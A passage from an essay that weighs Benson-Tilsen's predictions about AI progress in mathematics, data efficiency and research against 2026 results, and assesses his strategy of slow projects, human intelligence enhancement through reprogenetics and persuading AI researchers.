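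The Jacobian counterexample is also hard to attribute to a lucky search. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao noted that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. But a counterexample can settle a question without giving mathematicians a concept to use elsewhere.

The best evidence of a new idea comes from a smaller result in August, also about the function in the Riemann hypothesis. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude did not prove it then but made significant progress on a related problem. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

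We can learn less about concepts from the larger proofs. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on. Their criticism suggests that important parts of the proof were not new, but it doesn't show how much AI added. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis might contain dozens of concepts that mathematicians would love to have, or it might be an enormous amount of algebra. Nobody can tell which until people can read it.

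In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that the real goal is understanding, for which solving problems is only a proxy (Tao et al., 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They meant human understanding, so their statement does not support the claim that AI lacks understanding, but it does explain why a long list of solved problems cannot by itself refute a prediction about concepts.

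A reader asked Benson-Tilsen whether his mind had changed now that LLMs had solved two of Erdős's lesser-known problems and helped to discover and prove an inequality in geometry. He replied "very little / hard to evaluate" and said he had not examined the work. He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began reading many concepts directly from LLMs' reasoning and using them in further theory, but that even this might turn out not to be much of a step towards general intelligence. The question mentions none of the famous problems, so it probably came before May, and his answer can't be taken as a judgment of later results.

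The first prediction is therefore undecided. AI has produced at least one idea that a leading mathematician considers new, and perhaps several, but not yet the many concepts that Benson-Tilsen specified. The 2023 prediction with the three-year deadline probably held. The new approach to Erdős's problem comes closest to an exception, but there is little sign that a whole field had adopted it by July 2026.

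The second prediction has failed, at least for mathematics. Maynard's remark describes insightful work, and the model chose its own approach. People still chose the general problem and checked the answer, but human scientists also often work on problems that someone else has set. This doesn't settle whether AI can do equally insightful work in experimental science, where feedback is slower and less certain than it is from a proof checker.

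### Learning from less data

The third prediction has held so far. In June 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast put the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). That is close to a million times as much language as a person learns from. A model that passed Benson-Tilsen's test by needing 300 times less data would still need more than 3,000 times as much as a person, so the test is far easier than matching human learning. It also gets easier with time, because the model only has to equal the LLMs of about 2024.

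In 2025 Benson-Tilsen also said he would be very surprised if AI soon reached modern performance with 1,000 times less human data. He later explained that he had first guessed a 1,000-fold or 10,000-fold reduction, but lowered the number to 300 because people were asking for the least impressive thing AI would not do. A 20-fold reduction might not surprise him, since much of the data is poor and algorithms improve.

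Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of data will slow AI progress without stopping it, because software progress partly means getting the same abilities from less data. An AI that designed a much more efficient learning algorithm inside a data centre could then apply it to the outside world. This is a reason to expect the prediction to fail eventually, but the algorithm is still hypothetical.

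Benson-Tilsen wrote that a model with GPT-4's abilities would confuse and somewhat frighten him if it had been trained on less than ten times as much text as a well-read adult has read, but that it would not necessarily mean AGI was close. He also did not think that AI's need for so much data strongly implied that AGI was far away.

### Longer tasks and faster research

Cole Wyeth, another LessWrong user who doubted confident forecasts of short timelines, proposed a test that is easier to score. In a comment on the 2025 dialogue, he argued that LLMs were most clearly weak at acting in the world, citing one that could not run a vending machine business without making terrible decisions. If AI became competent at such things, he would be at least 75% confident in short timelines. When asked to be specific, he said he would change his mind if AI's "time horizon" on realistic software tasks passed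 8 to 16 hours. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, which is within Wyeth's range. Models have since gone well beyond that range on at least one kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. Still, success half the time is weak reliability, and Wyeth's word "realistic" leaves room to argue about messier work.

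This counts against Wyeth's reason for doubt more than against Benson-Tilsen's. Benson-Tilsen had replied that he did not consider such competence a strong sign of imminent danger, and that he would not be very surprised if AI soon drove cars or managed vending machines. He expected AI to progress gradually from short tasks to longer ones.

His doubts about AI research are more open to challenge. He accepted that AI would help with some parts of it, but questioned whether the help would keep growing and reach every part, including the search for really new ideas. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* looks for a speed-up in the public record. METR's researchers had AI agents collect histories of discoveries in several fields, plotted them over time, and looked for a change in slope, treating January 2026 as the most likely point for one.

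They found that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Progress in mathematics had probably accelerated too, but the researchers considered it hard to measure. They found no clear acceleration in any of the seven data series they examined for algorithms, which included the speed of training small AI models, the strength of a chess program and the matrix multiplication exponent.

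The matrix multiplication entry is now out of date because of OpenAI's autumn result. That result may not matter much for AI research, because the exponent describes how the work grows for very large matrices, and a method with a better exponent can still be slower at practical sizes. The other series are better evidence for Benson-Tilsen, but they cover only published work. METR warned that AI companies might be finding more efficient algorithms and keeping them secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Fable 5 will help with developing frontier LLMs, so outsiders may have worse tools for this work than Anthropic's own staff.

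The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. The Redwood forecast from earlier that year was more cautious, with the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%.

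METR's findings and this estimate can both be true, because a speed-up inside one company might not appear in public records. The estimate is serious evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view if it includes the search for new ideas. If it mostly reflects faster coding and experiments, it is compatible with his view, which always allowed for AI taking over that work.

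## The strategy: plans that take decades, abler humans and persuasion

Benson-Tilsen's strategy depends on his forecast and on two beliefs about alignment. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he wrote that alignment is very hard and that no one has good reason to think any current idea would work. He also wrote that if AGI came within five years, everyone would die, because researchers would not have solved alignment well enough.

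He pointed out that this doesn't make early AGI less likely, but he thought it should affect what people work on. Many people can do nothing useful if AGI is five years away, and he would rather they worked on something that helps in 20 or 50 years than spent the time worrying. He also asked alignment researchers to stay open to ideas that might take 20 years to produce results. He still supported alignment research, a moratorium on AI capabilities research, and efforts to explain the danger. In an August 2026 *FAQ* about whether AGI is coming too soon for genetic methods to help, he called work towards a pause or ban a top priority.

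He gave little argument for either belief in 2023. In the *FAQ* he compares alignment to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in 15 years. The comparison shows how hard he thinks the problem is, but it isn't evidence, because his opponents deny that today's researchers are that far from a solution. Anyone who thinks alignment is only moderately hard has reason to spend more on it now and less on slow alternatives. But his argument about how to divide money doesn't depend on his pessimism.

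### Why slow projects get nothing

Benson-Tilsen argues that funders of work on existential risk can divide their money badly, even if their forecasts are correct, because none of them has checked what the others already fund. Suppose nearly all of them rightly think AGI is likely within ten years. Each ranks the available projects and funds the top few. Because they share a forecast, their rankings look alike, so the same fast projects get all the money and a project that would help only in 30 years gets none. The shortage then sustains itself, because people don't propose slow projects they expect nobody to fund, and funders see few good ones.

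The following numbers are an illustration, not his. Funders have ten units of money. There is a 60% chance that AGI comes early, in which case only fast projects help, and a 40% chance that it comes late, in which case only slow ones do. Benefits grow with the square root of spending, so four times the money buys twice the benefit. If *x* units go to fast projects, the expected benefit is

V(x) = 0.6√x + 0.4√(10 − x)

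This is highest when the last bit of money does equal good in both places, which requires x/(10 − x) = (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, or about 6.9 units for fast projects and 3.1 for slow ones. That split gives 2.28, which is 20% more than the 1.90 from spending everything on fast projects. Moving one unit from an all-fast budget to slow projects achieves almost four-fifths of that gain, so funders don't need to agree on the exact split.

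The gain depends on diminishing returns. If each extra unit did as much good as the last, the best choice would be to put everything on the likelier scenario. The gain also shrinks quickly as confidence in early AGI rises. At 90%, slow projects should get only about 0.12 units, and the gain is 0.6%. The gain would be smaller still if fast projects also helped in the late scenario, as alignment research might. Benson-Tilsen is right that the argument can hold when the consensus is correct, but it matters much less if the consensus probability of early AGI is close to 100%.

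A commenter on the post's Effective Altruism Forum version drew attention to a report that supports the opposite conclusion. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave two reasons to favor work aimed at early AI. We have a better idea of what will be useful soon, and later scenarios will receive much more work anyway, so an extra unit of effort now adds less to them. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that:

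value of early work / value of late work = (ratio of probabilities, early to late) × (ratio of relevance, early to late) × (ratio of total work, late to early)

With median estimates from a few of his colleagues, this came to 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. Work on the early scenario therefore came out about three times as valuable, even though his colleagues thought that scenario less than a quarter as likely as the late one. But in a second model, where work today attracts more work later, late-scenario work was about 1.5 times as valuable as early-scenario work. The estimates also varied widely, with those for the ratio of total work ranging from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt concluded that both kinds of work were of similar value, with a weak case for shifting towards early scenarios.

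In 2015 early AI was the neglected scenario. If Benson-Tilsen is right that most of the money now assumes AGI within a decade, diminishing returns are a weaker reason to fund work on that scenario. Cotton-Barratt's point about future work still applies to anything that people could do equally well in 2046, but much less to a plan that takes 40 years, since nobody can make up for a late start by working harder.

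More recently, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* judged that efforts to prevent AI takeover probably achieve the most if AGI is 2 to 10 years away, and that direct work is best suited to the shorter end of that range. Benson-Tilsen thinks that very short timelines leave few ways to succeed. This disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is.

### Borrowed beliefs

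Benson-Tilsen also doubts that the consensus on short timelines is as well founded as it looks. In *Dangers of deference*, written in September 2022, he listed what can go wrong when people adopt one another's opinions. They don't learn the reasons behind an opinion, so they can't tell which new evidence should change it. Copying also contributes to information cascades, one of his worries about published forecasts, and leads people to overlook the same options.

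In *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025), Benson-Tilsen recalls that when people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave a technical account of how it would help with alignment. He now wishes he had said that he did it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was working on it. He suspects that deference to Yudkowsky led the field to invest too much in technical research and too little in persuading everyone not to build AGI. He thinks some deference is unavoidable, but wants people to admit to it. If someone tells him they expect AGI soon because Alice does, he can examine Alice's reasons.

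Wei Dai, who had criticized Yudkowsky's strategy in earlier posts, replied that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have studied these questions and formed their own view. Benson-Tilsen answered that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, but that each question could take a career to master. Dai's objection is fair for the few questions that a person's whole plan depends on, and the date of AGI is often one of them.

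In June 2025 Benson-Tilsen conjectured that group beliefs change in a similar way to political regimes. When a regime falls, the faction that takes over is by default the one best prepared to seize power, as Khomeini's was in Iran after a revolt that many other groups had joined. If beliefs about AGI timelines changed this way, people who stopped believing AGI was far away adopted the most readily available alternative, whether or not it had the best evidence.

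Benson-Tilsen calls the consensus "somewhat overconfident" and "somewhat unreal", but these are impressions, and he has not measured how many people are deferring. Demski gave one example when he admitted that his estimate followed whoever he had last talked to, which is the sort of openness Benson-Tilsen asks for. Deference can make a consensus look stronger than it is, but the consensus may still be right. Pointing out deference also doesn't rebut forecasters who publish their reasons.

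### Human intelligence enhancement

In the 2023 post, Benson-Tilsen recommended two further measures, one of which is making people more intelligent. He argued that if alignment is too hard for us to solve in time but enhanced people could solve it, having them one year sooner is almost as valuable as AGI arriving one year later. In that case, humanity survives if the enhanced people solve alignment before AGI arrives, and either change gives them an extra year. He presumably wrote "almost" because delaying AGI also gives every other plan an extra year.

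He now concentrates on reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. In the version he hopes for, a laboratory would make eggs or sperm from stem cells and shift the genome towards variants associated with a trait. It could do this by editing the genome repeatedly, selecting whole chromosomes, or recombining and selecting cells over several rounds. According to the *FAQ*, researchers probably already know enough about these variants, from data on living people, to make a child likely to have a world-class intellect. The main work left is in stem cell biology.

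An obvious objection to reprogenetics is that children take time to grow up. Benson-Tilsen puts this delay at 15 to 20 years or more, on top of the time needed to develop the technology, and concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. Enhancing adults would avoid the delay, but he expects adult methods to take decades too, because nobody has a clear path to a large effect. Adult brains are less flexible and hard to reach, and each test on a volunteer might take a year and produce one data point. In the comments under *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), he allowed that brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster. He would probably leave reprogenetics to join an adult enhancement project on the scale of the Manhattan Project if there were one.

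A commenter under the *FAQ* objected that the many small genetic effects for which geneticists have evidence may not add up when someone combines them in one child, and that side effects could take decades to appear. Benson-Tilsen expects developers to stop after shifting a few traits by several standard deviations, because pushing any trait too far would cause health problems. He also believes that the wealth of data from living people probably makes it unnecessary to test the whole procedure on intelligence before using it. The commenter's objection is strongest against this last claim, because very few living people are several standard deviations above average, so there is little data in the range the plan targets.

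The ethical objections concern what society would do with the technology. Critics of *New cause area*, his March 2026 appeal to the Effective Altruism Forum, cited the history of eugenics. One argued that inventors can't control how others use a technology, and that people who regard another group as genetically inferior have repeatedly treated it cruelly. Benson-Tilsen replies that eugenics lets an authority decide which traits are good, whereas he wants parents to decide and the technology to be cheap and widely available. He expects enhanced children to vary so much that they would not form a distinct group. He also wants to keep his concern about AI separate from his practical aims, so that nobody pressures parents for the good of humanity. Leaving parents free to choose makes the plan easier to defend but less certain to help with AI, because enough parents must choose intelligence and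 enough of their children must choose to work on the problem.

He guesses that public opinion is split about 45 to 55 on preventing disease and 30 to 70 on raising intelligence. If so, the subject is less taboo than many people assume, but his strategy depends on raising intelligence, the less popular use.

Enhanced people might also build AGI sooner. Benson-Tilsen argued in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that enhancement would still reduce the risk on balance, then collected the reasons for thinking otherwise in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. The worry is especially serious on his own view of AGI, because if AGI depends on a few original thinkers discovering the missing ideas, more such thinkers should bring it closer. Enhancement helps only if it speeds up alignment, or the effort to prevent AGI, by more than it speeds up AGI. He suggests that a credible route to abundance through human brainpower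 would weaken the case for building AGI, but he expects this effect to be small.

### The Berkeley Genomics Project

Benson-Tilsen's organisation tries to speed up reprogenetics without running a laboratory. According to *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, the group's work in its first year included a summit with more than 100 attendees, recorded talks, a book on possible methods, and introductions between researchers and funders. Next, he hoped to publish papers on chromosome selection and perhaps set up an independent body to check genetic predictions. Donors had already covered the minimum budget, and more money would pay for things such as event staff and academic consultants.

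He thinks the neglected work is in technologies that are too speculative for companies and too controversial for many academics. He doesn't claim that the project can speed up gene editing or DNA sequencing, which already have large research fields. In the *FAQ* he asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to accelerate enhancement. Being third is worth more only if the work can succeed, and he says this is hard to judge. He also warns donors that the team is two people, neither of them a trained biologist or geneticist, and that much of the field is blocked by regulation, which they had no plans to tackle directly. The project's Manifund page lists "nothing especially useful happens" as the most likely result if the project fails.

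### Persuading the people who build AI

Benson-Tilsen also proposes what he calls "confrontation-worthy empathy". He suspects it is possible to understand an AI researcher thoroughly enough to tell them that everyone will die if their work succeeds, and have them take it in.

This is hard because the person must openly oppose the researcher while leaving the researcher free to think. The person also needs sound technical arguments, patience with difficult emotions, and enough social skill to get the conversation. A clumsy attempt might make the researcher harder to persuade later. Benson-Tilsen sees related skills in therapists and in people who practise "Circling", a group exercise in close attention to one another. But he thinks such groups don't keep moving on to harder problems as mathematicians do.

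One commenter objected that anyone who says "everyone will die" has already failed at this kind of empathy, because the phrase ignores how the listener expects people to communicate. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was describing an understanding deep enough to make such a phrase usable, not recommending it as an opening. He would first make clear that he was reporting his own view and did not assume the listener shared it. The commenter thought this a good step but not enough, since experts find it jarring when someone makes very confident claims about their field. This seems right, and many experts reject this particular claim. Another commenter pointed out that persuading one person is already very hard, and that the strategy would require persuading so many people that no remaining group could build AGI anyway.

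Another reader thought that Benson-Tilsen's two proposals were plans for "civilization improvement", not alignment, and would have preferred him to argue for them on their own merits. The description is accurate, but it isn't a strong objection, because a strategy for reducing existential risk could succeed if people decided not to build AGI. The reader also pointed out that AI may transform society over the decades these plans require. This is harder to answer, so the plans need to allow for that change.

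### If AGI comes soon

In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement matters even on short timelines. If enhanced people would make the world safe in 50 years, speeding up the work so that they do it in 40 would prevent extinction in cases where AGI would have arrived between those dates. He calculates the benefit for a constant 5% or 10% chance of AGI each year. The last two rows of the table apply the same calculation to forecasts that are not his.

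| Forecast | AGI within 15 years | No AGI for 40 years | Risk removed by success in year 40 instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance each year | 54% | 13% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% chance each year | 79% | 1.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% chance each year | 96% | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 80% within 10 years, the rest spread evenly over the next 90 | 81% | 13% | 2.2 |

The second and last forecasts give AGI almost the same chance of arriving within 15 years, but the benefit is twice as large in the last. The benefit depends on how much probability is left for the distant decades. Someone can therefore expect AGI soon and still have reason to support enhancement, if they take seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive much later than they expect. At 20% a year, the benefit almost disappears.

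These figures are also upper limits, because they assume that enhanced people are certain to succeed. If they have a 50% chance, the benefit halves. Speeding up the work by one year instead of ten gives roughly a tenth of the benefit, and even one year would be a lot for a small organisation to achieve.

A pause in AI development could give a slow plan time to work. Benson-Tilsen compares a pause without a longer-term plan to bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull, and he argues that people who win a pause will regret not having started on enhancement earlier. This is a good reason to begin before anyone knows whether a pause will happen. But the pause would have to last for decades, because after five years the first enhanced children would still be small. If AGI would otherwise arrive soon, the chance that enhancement saves anyone can't exceed the chance of a pause that long.

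Persuasion has no built-in 20-year delay, so short timelines weaken this part of the strategy less. Persuasion could also help bring about the pause that enhancement would need. But Benson-Tilsen only suspects that the kind of empathy he describes is possible, and if AGI is close, people would have to learn it quickly.
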